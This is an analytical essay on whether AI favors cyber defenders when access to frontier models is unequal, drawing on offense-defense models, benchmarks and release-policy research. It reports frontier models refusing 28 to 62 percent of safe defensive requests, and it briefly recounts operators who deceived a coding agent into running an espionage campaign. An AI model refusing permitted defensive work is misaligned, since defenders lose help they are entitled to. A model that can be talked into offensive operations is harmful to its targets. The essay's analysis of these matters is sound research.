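# Does AI still help defenders when access to the strongest models is unequal?

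## The defense argument and what it assumes

AI systems can now find security flaws in software, and some can also write code to exploit them. People disagree about whether this makes the world less safe. The defense argument holds that it need not, because the use of AI in defense at least offsets what AI adds to attack. The argument relies on an equal-access assumption, which is that attackers and defenders can use AI of the same strength, at the same time and on similar terms. Often they can't, because developers release some frontier models (the most capable models at a given time) to chosen customers first, a government order has taken others offline, and the models that anyone can download are weaker than the best ones.

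Most of the evidence comes from cybersecurity. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, expected some of AI's largest and earliest effects there, because the field is digital throughout and developers can generate training data and test results quickly. Records are also unusually good. Software makers and governments publish security flaws with dates, so researchers can compare firms that had a model with firms that did not. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, did this for Project Glasswing, a program that gave selected companies early access to a strong model. Results from software may not apply to other fields. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it.

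### One flaw, from discovery to repair

Apache ActiveMQ is a free program that passes messages between other programs, and thousands of organizations run it. For 13 years its code contained a security flaw. Sunkavally (2026) explained in *10 Minutes with Claude* that an attacker could use one of the program's management functions to make a server fetch a configuration file from elsewhere and then run any command. Sunkavally, who works for the security company Horizon3.ai, found the flaw with Anthropic's AI model Claude and described the work as "80% Claude with 20% gift-wrapping by a human" (quoted in The Stack).

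An exploit is a working method of using a vulnerability. This exploit required a login, but many installations still accept "admin" as both user name and password. On some versions, an older flaw removed the login requirement, and the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore warned that an attacker who combined that flaw with the exploit could take over the whole system.

The Apache project had a patch for the flaw ready in late March 2026 and published its security advisory on April 6. Help Net Security's *Claude helps researcher dig up decade-old Apache ActiveMQ RCE vulnerability (CVE-2026-34197)* (2026) reported on April 9 that there was no sign of attacks. One week later, according to SC Media, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit, and it asked federal bodies to install the patch by April 30. Around then, SC Media reported, the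 Shadowserver Foundation counted nearly 3,000 servers in Asia alone that were still vulnerable, although the patch was free.

The ActiveMQ flaw was not a zero-day, a vulnerability that attackers are already using when it becomes public, before a patch is available. A flaw in the database engine SQLite came closer in July 2025. Only attackers knew of it until Google's AI agent Big Sleep identified it in time for a patch. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, count this among the concrete defensive results so far.

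Claude is a closed model, which means Anthropic does not release its weights, the learned parameters that determine how it responds. Customers use it over the internet, through Anthropic or a cloud company, and never hold a copy. By contrast, anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own machines and modify it, and the developer cannot recall it. This difference matters most for safeguards, which are the training, filters and monitoring used to refuse or block harmful requests. Anthropic can watch for misuse and close accounts, but no provider monitors people who run an open-weight model themselves, and they can retrain it to stop refusing.

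### The argument in steps

The defense argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The skill that finds flaws for attack also finds them for repair.
2. Attackers and defenders can both get AI with that skill.
3. Both can turn its output into results: attackers into break-ins, defenders into repaired systems.
4. Therefore defenders lose nothing on balance when such AI spreads, and may gain.

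The first premise has good support. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* (November 2026) introduced a single model that the company had trained both to find exploitable vulnerabilities and to develop fixes. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) measured how much offensive and defensive work overlap. It split security work into an analysis that explains a flaw, a proof of concept that shows someone can trigger it, and an exploit that achieves something harmful. Defenders want proofs of concept because these confirm that a flaw is real and that a patch has closed it. The researchers asked two models to write exploits, with and without a working proof of concept. For the 27 flaws whose proof of concept security experts had rated closest to a finished attack, having it raised one model's successes from 15 to 26 and the other's from 21 to 26. A defender's proof of concept can therefore bring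 an attacker much closer to a working exploit, although milder ones, such as those that merely crash a program, helped far less.

On the second premise, attackers do get capable AI. In 2025 a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used Anthropic's coding agent to run an espionage campaign against roughly thirty organizations. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that the operators deceived the model into treating the work as defensive testing and left an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work to it. But the argument needs a stronger claim than "both can get it", which would be true even if defenders got a model six months after attackers did. In June 2026 the R Street Institute, a US think tank that favors free markets, made the stronger version explicit. It asked readers to assume that a bank and its attacker have "the same advanced AI system", and argued that the bank then wins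 because it can scan its own source code directly.

The third premise equates the attacker's job with the defender's, which is rather different. An attacker can stop once one exploit works on one target. After a defender finds a vulnerability, somebody still has to write, test and distribute a patch, and then every owner of an affected machine has to install it.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not follow from them alone. If AI doubles both the rate at which attackers find ways in and the rate at which defenders fix them, the premises don't determine whether break-ins rise or fall. The argument also needs a reason to think that defenders gain more than attackers from the same tool.

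### Saxe's case for the defenders

Joshua Saxe, who has had a long career in corporate security, gives several such reasons in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026). Saxe points out that defenders far outnumber attackers and have far more GPUs, the chips that run AI models. Defenders also control the software and infrastructure under attack, so they can use AI to check it before release, when attackers can't yet reach it.

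Saxe also argues that defenders have more reason than attackers to adopt AI quickly. In Saxe's account, a skilled and well-funded team can already break into any organization it wants, as companies discover whenever they hire testers to try. AI therefore adds little to such a team's success, while defenders are already losing. By July 2026, AI that helps attackers deceive people had been widely available for years, but attackers had not transformed their operations with it, which Saxe takes as some confirmation.

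Saxe concludes that developers should offer frontier cyber capabilities widely through closed models, while monitoring use and responding quickly to abuse. Saxe argues that restriction would mostly hurt defenders, because attackers avoid monitored services and can turn to open-weight models, which Saxe estimates are only a few months behind. Saxe wants defenders to have "an unfair advantage" rather than equal access, and expects wide release to provide it because attackers will largely choose to avoid the best tools. The 2025 espionage campaign is some evidence against that expectation, since its operators chose a monitored service, although Anthropic caught them.

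Lohn had examined the same advantages a year earlier and found a limit to each.

- **Numbers** help because defenders share what they learn. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, makes a similar point: a discovery by one AI can quickly reach everyone who uses the affected program. But AI may also bring in new attackers by lowering the skill required, and it lets each attacker run many agents.
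- **Computing power** helps most inside the defender's own network, where an intruder who moves large amounts of data or runs a heavy model risks detection. It helps much less against an attacker who studies open-source code on a computer elsewhere, as anyone could have done with ActiveMQ.
- **Control of the system** is worth little to an owner who lacks the expertise to configure it well, and by Lohn's account most organizations are in that position, including much of critical infrastructure. Lohn thinks AI at the level of a human expert could bring them close to the best-defended companies, *if* it becomes widely available.

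In *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity* (June 2026), Saxe also appeals to history, citing the 1990s disputes over encryption and later ones over Metasploit (a toolkit of ready-made exploits) and fuzzing (feeding a program malformed input until it breaks). People feared each technology, and each time, in Saxe's telling, openness proved right. These are reasonable precedents for software that anyone can copy at almost no cost, since a hobbyist could use the same Metasploit as a bank. But frontier AI runs on expensive hardware, and its owner can decide who uses it, so the precedents lend more support to the argument under equal access than under today's unequal access.

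### Who counts as a defender

Saxe's advantages apply to defenders as a whole. *The dual-use gap*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to treating defenders as one group. It accepts that AI helps defenders review code and write patches, and that it helps attackers too, but denies that the two effects cancel out. If AI makes both sides several times better, the whole contest speeds up, mistakes do more damage, and anyone who doesn't get the defensive benefits is in more danger than before. The post therefore questions who is included when people say that AI will defend "us". A frontier laboratory can hire incident responders and use its own unreleased models, but a three-person startup, a volunteer who maintains open-source software, and most schools can't.

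An invented example shows how this can be true while the defense argument is also true on average. Suppose 1,000 organizations each have a 10 percent chance of a break-in every year, for an expected total of 100. AI then halves the risk for 700 of them and raises it to 15 percent for the other 300. The expected total falls to 80, with 35 break-ins in the first group and 45 in the second, so the 300 organizations that are worse off suffer more than half of the break-ins. A reader commenting on the post made the same point, that security may improve overall while risk becomes concentrated among weaker actors.

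The post offers no data on whether this is happening. Its examples, including a compromised software package that reached OpenAI, show that attacks continue and that even strong organizations depend on shared code, but they don't show small organizations doing worse than large ones. Woodward and Rogoyski reach a similar view from the research literature, though, and are more precise about the condition. They say the defensive benefit goes to those who can "access, afford and operate" the most capable systems.

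The objection also doesn't settle how widely to release the models. R Street makes much the same complaint, that small organizations lose out, and blames restricted release. Wide release helps schools and startups if they go undefended because they can't get the model, but it may help their attackers more if the problem is that they have no one to run it.

### Three gaps in access, and a separate problem

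An access gap is any difference between attackers and defenders in when they get a capability, how much of it they can run, or what the model will do for them.

The gap in time is the easiest to picture. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (October 2026) describes a "defender's window", a limited period in which to strengthen protections before advanced offensive capabilities become widely available. This head start helps only the defenders who have access during that period. A hospital still waiting for approval may face a criminal group that already has an open-weight model good enough to attack it, in which case the attackers have the head start.

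Even when two sides get the same model at the same time, one may be able to run more copies of it. In an April 2026 interview with Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that a million copies of an AI hacker are much more dangerous than a thousand, so computing power matters even after both countries have the model. Huang answered that China already has plenty of chips and energy. He also expects thousands of AI agents to guard each working agent. If he is right, defenders will need a lot of computing power too. A model can also solve harder problems when it is given more computation, so the side with less computing power may run fewer copies and get worse work from each.

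The third gap concerns refusals. Saebo and colleagues tested seven closed models and three open-weight ones. Five of the closed models refused every request classed as unsafe, but also refused between 28 and 62 percent of the safe ones. The open-weight models rarely refused anything and completed 59 to 64 percent of the unsafe tasks. The boundary between safe and unsafe is less firm than these figures suggest, since the experts who graded the proofs of concept agreed on it in only 82 percent of paired judgments. Still, the problem has already come up in practice. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The frontier models that Hugging Face turned to for help refused some of the critical defensive work, and its staff switched to open-weight models.

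These gaps don't always matter. Lohn notes that even a model that is better in every way gives no benefit on a task that a worse one can do, and that a cheap model may have the advantage when the outcome depends on volume.

Defenders may also struggle to use the tools they have, which is a separate problem from unequal access. Saxe concedes that frontier models are "only one ingredient" and that turning them into dependable defensive work is the hard part. A 2026 commentary from RUSI, a British defense think tank, suggests that if both sides can use comparable tools, the advantage will move to whatever people can still add, such as niche skills or a contact inside the target. One way to tell the two problems apart is to ask whether the defender's trouble would go away if they were given the attacker's model today, with as much computing power and as few refusals. The owners of those 3,000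 ActiveMQ servers would still have needed someone to install a free patch.

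## What equal access would give each side

Even if both sides had equal access to the same model, defenders could end up worse off than before. The outcome depends partly on how good the model is, because AI progress can favor attackers while both sides are weak and defenders once both are strong.

### Growth on both sides

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, used simple mathematical models of ground invasions and searches for software flaws to study what happens when attackers and defenders increase their investment at the same pace. In both models, rising investment favored the attacker at first and the defender later.

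A border wall illustrates the reason. If a country can afford to wall off only half its border, an invader goes through the other half. Walling off all of it costs twice as much but gives far more than twice the protection. Garfinkel and Dafoe give the historical example of the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that stopped short of the Belgian border, partly because of cost. Germany took advantage of that gap in its successful invasion in the Second World War. Garfinkel and Dafoe think the defense would plausibly have done better if both sides had had twice the resources.

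In software, the equivalent of the border is the full set of flaws in a system, and an attacker gains from each flaw the defender has missed. For simplicity, Garfinkel and Dafoe assumed that what one side finds doesn't affect what the other finds, that no new flaws appear during the search, and that each side finds flaws in proportion to its effort until none are left.

Suppose a system has 100 flaws. The attacker finds each flaw with probability *a*, and the defender independently finds it with probability *d* and repairs every flaw found. The attacker can use a flaw only if the attacker finds it (*a*) and the defender misses it (1 − *d*), so the average number of usable flaws is 100 × *a* × (1 − *d*).

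| Attacker finds (*a*) | Defender finds (*d*) | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 56 |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 6 |

When both sides find 10 percent of 100 flaws, the defender has by chance repaired one of the attacker's 10, which leaves 9 usable. When both find 90 percent, the defender has repaired 81 of the attacker's 90, which also leaves 9. The defender does worst in the middle, when both find 50 percent and 25 flaws remain usable. AI that raises both sides from 10 to 50 percent therefore nearly triples the number of usable flaws even though access is equal, and further progress to 90 percent brings the number back down. Unequal ability can matter more, since an attacker who finds 80 percent has 56 usable flaws against a defender who finds 30 percent, more than twice the worst equal case.

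Nobody knows where real software falls on this curve, because finding out would require counting undiscovered flaws. In 2019 Garfinkel and Dafoe called the short-term effect of automated flaw-finding ambiguous. They expected defenders to win decisively only if the tools could find a large majority of the flaws in a system, and find them faster than developers introduce new ones.

### When one flaw is enough

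If a single flaw is enough for a break-in, the defender's safety depends on the chance that the attacker has at least one usable flaw. In the example, that chance is above 99.9 percent when both sides find 90 percent of the 100 flaws, which leaves nine usable on average. When both find 99 percent, the average falls to about one, but the chance is still 63 percent.

Lohn describes a more extreme case, in which a strong defensive agent anticipates and deals with a million weaknesses and attack techniques, while a much weaker attacking agent comes up with a thousand. If the defender missed even one of those thousand, the attacker has a way in.

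But one flaw is often not enough for an attack to succeed. Lohn also notes that an intruder may have to get past a firewall, antivirus software and monitoring, and a mistake at any stage can end the attack. If the attacker in the example needed a usable flaw in each of three separate layers, and had a 63 percent chance of having one in each, the chance of having all three would be 25 percent. Lohn cites Heartbleed as a flaw that was enough on its own, because it let attackers read users' private information directly from the servers of affected websites.

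The number of vulnerabilities hardly matters for some defenders. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), which looks at organizations that are slow to adopt new defenses, relies on the finding that attackers already have more vulnerabilities than they can exploit. If so, fixing some of them doesn't reduce break-ins until fewer remain than attackers can exploit, and AI that increases attackers' capacity does harm even if it finds no new vulnerabilities.

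### Do both sides find the same flaws?

The independence assumption may be too pessimistic for defenders. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggested that highly optimized tools might find more similar sets of flaws than people do, and calculated that such overlap would favor the defender. Lohn considers the extreme case as an alternative, in which the stronger agent finds everything the weaker one finds. Equal ability would then leave the attacker with no usable flaws, and an attacker at 0.8 against a defender at 0.3 would have 50 instead of 56.

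People searching separately already find some of the same flaws. In a mailing-list discussion of AI-found vulnerabilities, the Linux kernel maintainer greg k-h (2026) reported that different groups were sending in the same flaw within the few days it takes to merge a fix. Bagnall (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, estimated that Samba, a free file-sharing program, gets more than one report for "maybe a third" of its valid security bugs.

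Experiments suggest that even two runs of the same AI model find only partly overlapping sets of flaws. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (Galea Curmi and Wilde, 2026) tested 24 combinations of AI model and agent software, running each twice on a real program whose flaws were not public. Of all the flaws found across the two runs, between 35 and 83 percent were found in both, depending on the model. If a defender made one such run, an attacker made the other, and both found the same number of flaws, the defender would have missed between about 9 and 48 percent of the flaws the attacker found.

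Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *HoF-Bench*, which tested ten cheap models on 95 flaws that their company's AI had discovered earlier. On average, a single pass found 68 percent of the flaws that four identical passes found. A defender can therefore find more flaws by searching again, preferably with several models, because different models miss different flaws. An attacker can do the same, so the advantage may go to whoever can pay for more searches. Repetition also had limits in this test, as every model missed the same 11 flaws in all four passes, even after preparing notes on the code and being told which files to examine.

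### Can defenders find nearly everything?

The later, defensive part of Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve requires defenders to find nearly every flaw. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) works out when that is possible for attacks on AI systems, such as malicious prompts. The defender eventually covers every possible attack if the number of attacks is finite, each round of testing has at least some fixed chance of finding any given one, and every repair works and lasts. With 100 attacks and a 10 percent chance per round, the paper's formula gives at least 95 percent confidence of full coverage after 77 rounds.

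If the set of possible attacks keeps growing, the defender can eventually block each one, but at every moment some other attack may still be open. Software looks more like this case. Lohn expects AI to produce more code to protect and to make that code more complicated. AI could also help developers replace weak code and build more programs whose security they can prove mathematically, which would leave attackers fewer flaws to find.

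Speed also matters. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models a race in which attackers gather around an unpatched flaw and attract others, while the defender has to discover the flaw and then work through a queue of repairs. The average number of exploits per flaw stays finite only if the group of attackers grows more slowly than both the defender's discovery rate and the patching capacity left over after keeping up with new flaws. The paper's starting example meets this condition, with attackers growing at a rate of 0.15, discovery at 0.25 and spare patching capacity at 0.20, but attackers still exploit the average flaw 34 times before the defender repairs it.

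Cosandal and colleagues then doubled the AI capability of both sides. Spare patching capacity jumped to 1.20, because the rate of new flaws stayed the same. But discovery rose only to 0.50 while attacker growth rose to 0.55, so the average became infinite. A few flaws remain undiscovered for so long, and attract so many attackers, that no finite average exists.

The example is good evidence that equal improvement *can* hurt defenders, but its numbers are invented and the result is sensitive to them. The researchers doubled how quickly attackers gather but didn't change the rate at which each one completes an exploit and leaves. If that rate also doubles, the same formula gives an average of about 7 exploits per flaw, far fewer than the original 34.

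### A contest between equally equipped agents

*Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) reports 23 matches between teams using the same AI model on Hack The Box, a platform for practicing hacking. In each match, two teams received identical Linux machines that contained vulnerabilities. Each team ran two agents based on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, one defending its own machine and the other trying to break into the opponent's. Defending agents had an administrator's login, while attacking agents started with only the opponent's network address. A match lasted 15 minutes, and teams lost points if their machine's services went down.

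The 23 matches included 46 attempts at each role. Defenders patched at least one flaw in 25 attempts (54 percent), and attackers got into the other machine in 13 (28 percent), a statistically significant difference. But many defenders damaged their own machines, for example by changing login settings that were not vulnerable. Only 11 (24 percent) patched a flaw and kept every service fully available, and 7 of those (15 percent of all attempts) also had no intruder.

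Balassone and colleagues describe attack and defense as nearly equal under these stricter conditions, but it is safer to say that the contest was too small to show which did better. When success required keeping services running, the 95 percent confidence interval ran from a 14-point advantage for defenders to a 22-point advantage for attackers. The measures of attack and defense also aren't exact opposites. A defender who patched one flaw may have left others open. Under the strictest measure, a defender who patched something got credit for keeping intruders out even when the attacker had simply failed to find a way in.

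The result is still evidence against a simple claim of attacker advantage, and it shows how much depends on what counts as a successful defense. *SEC-bench* (2025) tested patching and proof-of-concept tasks separately. The best agents completed 34 percent of the patching tasks and 18 percent of the proof-of-concept tasks, a gap in the same direction as in the contest's first comparison. Neither figure includes the work of installing patches on other people's machines.

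The contest also left that work out, since each defender had full control of a single machine that no customers depended on. The time limit may have cut off longer attacks, and people had to redirect some of the agents. The first two authors work for Alias Robotics, the company behind the agent software. The AI model is also old by now, so the 28 percent break-in rate is a poor guide to what current attackers could do. In *ExploitGym* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview exploited 157 real-world vulnerabilities and GPT-5.5 exploited 120.

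### The same AI in different jobs

Attackers and defenders mostly do different work, so the same improvement in AI can be worth more to one of them. Lohn collected nine arguments that cyber conflict favors attackers and nine that it favors defenders, and considered how each would be affected by AI ranging from the error-prone assistants of early 2025 to systems better than any human expert. Lohn concluded that there was no single answer to which side AI would help more.

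An unreliable model may help attackers more than defenders, even if both sides have it. An attacker whose AI fails nine times out of ten can keep trying, and loses little unless the failures expose the attacker's methods. But a defensive agent that wrongly shuts down a server or installs a bad update may do as much damage as an attack. Lohn cites the faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024, which grounded airlines. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that AI tools are hard to adopt in critical sectors because there are no standard ways to assure their quality, a constraint attackers don't face. Greater reliability could remove much of this advantage for attackers.

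AI mostly speeds up slow work, such as finding flaws, writing patches and working out how an unfamiliar program functions, because computers already scan networks and copy files quickly. Attackers could then prepare an operation in days or weeks that used to take months, giving defenders less warning. But defenders can deliberately slow an intruder down by locking an account after several wrong passwords, or by requiring a person's approval before anyone encrypts a disk or transfers a large file. These delays reduce productivity somewhat, but a faster AI model doesn't let the attacker skip them.

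One side often knows less than the other and so has more to gain from AI. An attacker who gets into a power company's control system may not understand the equipment, and AI could explain which actions would do the most harm. The owners probably know their equipment already, so in Lohn's view they would gain less from the same explanation. In monitoring, defenders would gain more, because they can record almost everything that happens on their networks but often lack the staff to read it all. An AI that reliably investigated alerts day and night would help them a lot.

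AI also changes what defenders have to protect, even if they never use it for security. If a few AI models write much of the world's software, they may repeat the same mistake in thousands of programs, although developers could reduce this risk by telling the models to vary their designs. AI agents that replace human staff add vulnerabilities because attackers can manipulate them digitally. A company that removes its manual controls may also find it harder to recover from an attack.

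According to the summary of Lohn's report, published by the Georgetown University research center CSET, defenders could use their power to impose delays to gain more from AI than attackers do. For this to happen, AI has to reliably do the defensive tasks that currently overwhelm people, and defenders have to keep up with the faster discovery of flaws and attack methods. Equal access to a model helps with the first condition but doesn't ensure the second.

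### Missiles and pathogens

The pattern that Garfinkel and Dafoe found doesn't apply to every kind of conflict. They gave four conditions that together are enough to produce it:

- A full defense at any one point stops attacks there.
- With enough investment, the defender can fully defend every point.
- At some lower level of investment, the attacker can get through somewhere.
- The overall attack fails if it fails at every point, but one local success is enough to do real harm.

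Missile defense probably fails the second condition, because interceptors fired in very large numbers would get in each other's way. More investment on both sides means more damage. If each interceptor stops its missile 80 percent of the time and every missile that isn't stopped hits, 10 missiles against 10 interceptors produce 2 hits on average, and 100 against 100 produce 20.

Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens to future work, but the second condition looks difficult to meet there as well. Anyone can copy a software patch almost for free, but even if an AI model designed a vaccine in a day, people would still have to test it, manufacture it, transport it and persuade others to take it. Scientists published the genome of the virus that causes Covid-19 in January 2020, and the United Kingdom first authorized a vaccine against it that December, which was exceptionally fast. Using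 AI to speed up the design work would have removed only part of that wait.

Attackers also have physical work to do, because they must produce a pathogen and spread it. How much each side gains from equal access to a model therefore depends on what it lacks. A group with a laboratory but too little expertise could get that expertise from the model, while a health agency with the same model would still need factories and trial volunteers. The model may do little for a group without a laboratory. Some defenses, such as better ventilation and mask stockpiles, can work before anyone has identified the pathogen, but they depend mainly on what governments and building owners have paid for in advance.

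## A model of whom restriction delays

When a developer restricts an AI model, people without access can look for another way to get an adequate version of the same capability. They might steal the model's weights, train a copy on its answers or download a comparable foreign model. Restriction gives defenders a head start only if it delays attackers for longer than it delays defenders.

People disagree about whether restricting access delays attackers. The R Street Institute argues that restricted release has left small organizations behind without stopping attackers from getting models that are very good at finding flaws. An article in Lawfare is more favorable, describing early access for a few trusted organizations, such as Apple and the Linux Foundation, as a way for them to fix widely used software before attackers catch up.

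Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, built a mathematical model of this problem. A laboratory has already trained a powerful AI system and chooses among four policies:

- Controlled access, in which the model stays closed.
- A defender-first window, in which chosen defenders get the system early and everyone else can download it later, with safeguards.
- Safeguarded open weights, which anyone can download at once, with safeguards that a skilled user can remove.
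- Minimally restricted open weights, which anyone can download at once, with few safeguards.

Commey divides attackers by their access to substitutes for the restricted system. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies or organized criminal groups, can get a substitute if they wait. Opportunistic attackers have few substitutes and would misuse the system mainly if the laboratory made it easy to get. Ordinary defenders, such as small utilities or volunteers who maintain open-source software, can also find substitutes, but perhaps more slowly than a state can.

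### Who gets a substitute first

In the model, a group that obtains a substitute at a rate of λ per year waits 1/λ years on average, and the chance that it still has no substitute after *t* years is e^(−λt). At a rate of 2 per year, for example, the average wait is six months, and the chance of still having no substitute after a year is 14 percent.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example value |
|---|---|---|
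| λ_S | Rate at which sophisticated attackers obtain a substitute | 0.95 a year (average wait about 13 months) |
| λ_D | Rate at which ordinary defenders obtain a substitute | 0.70 a year (about 17 months) |
| μ | Rate at which chosen defenders put protection in place | 2.50 a year (about 5 months) |
| τ | Length of the defender-first window | Up to 2 years |
| q_S, q_D | Usefulness of the capability to sophisticated attackers and to defenders | 1.10 and 0.95 |
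| ρ | Discount rate, which makes later years count for less | 0.35 a year |

Commey chose these values as illustrations and did not estimate them from data.

The discount rate ρ can be read as a yearly chance that the capability stops mattering, perhaps because a better one replaces it. Under controlled access, a group's substitute arrives at rate λ, and the capability stops mattering at rate ρ. The substitute arrives first with probability λ/(λ + ρ), its share of the combined rate. In the example, this is 0.95/1.30, or 73 percent, for sophisticated attackers and 0.70/1.05, or 67 percent, for ordinary defenders. A higher λ raises this probability at any discount rate, so restriction gives sophisticated attackers an access advantage exactly when λ_S is greater than λ_D.

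The R Street Institute needs to show that this condition holds. Its evidence includes Fugu, a system that the Japanese company Sakana AI says performs as well as the restricted American models. Fugu's existence suggests that λ_S is high, but it doesn't show that λ_S is higher than λ_D, because an ordinary defender could presumably use Fugu too.

### What release adds for each group

Attackers can have an access advantage under restriction and still gain a lot from release. Release gives a group the whole capability, *q*, from the start. Under restriction, the group finds a substitute by time *t* with probability 1 − e^(−λt), so its expected capability at that time is q × (1 − e^(−λt)). Release therefore adds q·e^(−λt).

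If the capability is equally useful to both groups, release adds more for the group that is slower to find substitutes. In the example, the capability is slightly more useful to attackers, so which group gains more depends on timing. During roughly the first seven months, release adds more for sophisticated attackers, because few members of either group would have found a substitute that early. After one year, it has added 0.47 for ordinary defenders and 0.43 for sophisticated attackers.

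Commey gives two counterexamples to the idea that release favors defenders. In the first, defenders already find substitutes at a rate of 1.5 a year and attackers at 0.2, so after one year release adds 0.82 for attackers and only 0.22 for defenders. In the second, attackers find substitutes faster, at 2 a year against 0.5 for defenders, but the capability is five times as useful for attack as for defense, so release still adds slightly more for attackers (0.68 against 0.61).

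Both situations have plausible real examples. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argued that the effect of publishing research depends on who would have obtained the knowledge anyway ("counterfactual possession"). They thought that large technology companies defending their own platforms would often be the most likely to make a relevant AI discovery independently. Publishing it would then help attackers more, because the defenders would probably have had it anyway. Their example of knowledge far more useful for attack was uranium enrichment, since a centrifuge blueprint doesn't help anyone build a better bunker.

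### Protection before attackers catch up

A defender-first window works only if the chosen defenders put protection in place before the window closes and before sophisticated attackers obtain a substitute.

Suppose first that the window never closes. Defenders finish at rate μ and attackers obtain a substitute at rate λ_S, so defenders finish first with probability μ/(μ + λ_S), by the same reasoning as in the earlier race. With a window of τ years, one of the two events also has to happen before τ, which has probability 1 − e^(−(μ+λ_S)τ). When rates are constant, the time of the first event reveals nothing about which side it belongs to, so the two probabilities can simply be multiplied:

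P(defenders deploy in time) = μ/(μ + λ_S) × (1 − e^(−(μ+λ_S)τ))

The table gives the results for attackers who obtain substitutes at a rate of 2 a year, or after six months on average.

| Chosen defenders' average time to deploy | Six-month window | One-year window | Unlimited window |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 5 months (μ = 2.5) | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| 2 years (μ = 0.5) | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.20 |

A longer window barely helps in either row, because attackers usually have a substitute before the extra time begins. Faster deployment helps much more. In Commey's example of a nearly empty window, slow defenders (μ = 0.5) face attackers who find substitutes at a rate of 4 a year. A one-year window then succeeds 11 percent of the time, and lengthening it would barely raise that figure.

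Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, were more optimistic about head starts. They modeled a race over a few software flaws in weekly rounds. In the model, users take nine weeks to install a patch, and the attacker can either find the flaw independently or work backwards from the patch. The researchers estimated each step's weekly chance of success, for both attack and repair, by having GPT-5.1 play a panel of five security experts and rate five AI models from their benchmark results.

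When the attacker and defender both moved from the weakest of the five models (GPT-4o) to the strongest (Claude Mythos Preview), attack frequency rose from 0.27 to 0.34, but the defender's losses barely changed. When the defender had Mythos Preview and the attacker had only its predecessor, losses were 28 percent lower than when both had Mythos Preview. Across four successive releases, giving defenders the new model first was the laboratory's best choice in 80 to 95 percent of simulations.

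But the attackers in this model can't find substitutes, so they stay one generation behind until the laboratory releases the new system. This amounts to setting λ_S to zero. For Mythos Preview, Landolt and colleagues calculated a best window of 24 weeks. If attackers obtained substitutes after six months on average, they would have a 60 percent chance of getting one before that window ended. The simulations varied the ratings from the GPT-5.1 panel but not this assumption, so the 80 to 95 percent figure is weak evidence about a world with good foreign and open-weight models.

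### Attackers who have no substitute

The claim that attackers will get the capability anyway is least convincing for opportunistic attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe described a "Goldilocks zone" of people who gain the most from publication because they are skilled enough to apply published knowledge but not to discover it themselves. An AI model's weights are especially useful to people who couldn't afford to train the model.

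Commey represents this group with a yearly harm from misuse, m_O, which starts when anyone can download the system. In the example, controlled access lets through only 4 percent of this harm. Safeguards on open weights prevent 62 percent, although sophisticated attackers remove them. The safeguards also reduce the system's benefit to defenders by 13 percent because they interfere with legitimate work. Removable safeguards are therefore worth having if the casual misuse they prevent outweighs this and any other lost benefits.

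Two studies from RAND, a US research organization, suggest that the harm from opportunistic misuse may be rising quickly. One, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), was a randomized trial with 157 people, half of whom could use leading 2025 chatbots. Hardly anyone completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants, but the study's estimates were generally not statistically significant. Refusals slowed people down. Half of the participants with AI met at least one refusal, and 40 percent of them needed three or more follow-ups.

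Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, then gave the same challenges to Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, running models available in April 2026. With prompts that contained no real security knowledge, it solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The skill needed to use a capability can therefore fall sharply within months, which brings more people into the Goldilocks zone. Nobody was defending the targets, so the result doesn't show that a novice could break into a well-run company.

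Claude Code runs closed models that anyone can pay to use, so these attackers may not need open weights. Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyzes 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity over one year. The share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first half of the year to 56 percent in the second, although better detection may explain part of the increase. Monitored access lets some misuse through, and Commey's figure of 4 percent may be too low for a service with millions of customers.

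Guru and colleagues also found that an attacker's technical skill was only weakly related to the rest of the risk score (a correlation of 0.28). The score measures how concerning the use of AI was, not the damage it caused, and it covers only attackers whom Anthropic caught. Still, the finding is a reason not to assume that opportunistic attackers are unskilled. An unskilled group with money might buy access to a stolen model, while a capable programmer might have no substitute for the restricted one.

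### When broad release beats control

If sophisticated attackers find substitutes quickly enough, restriction may prevent too little harm to justify the burden it puts on defenders. Commey derives the threshold for a simple version of the model, where harm rises in proportion to attackers' capability.

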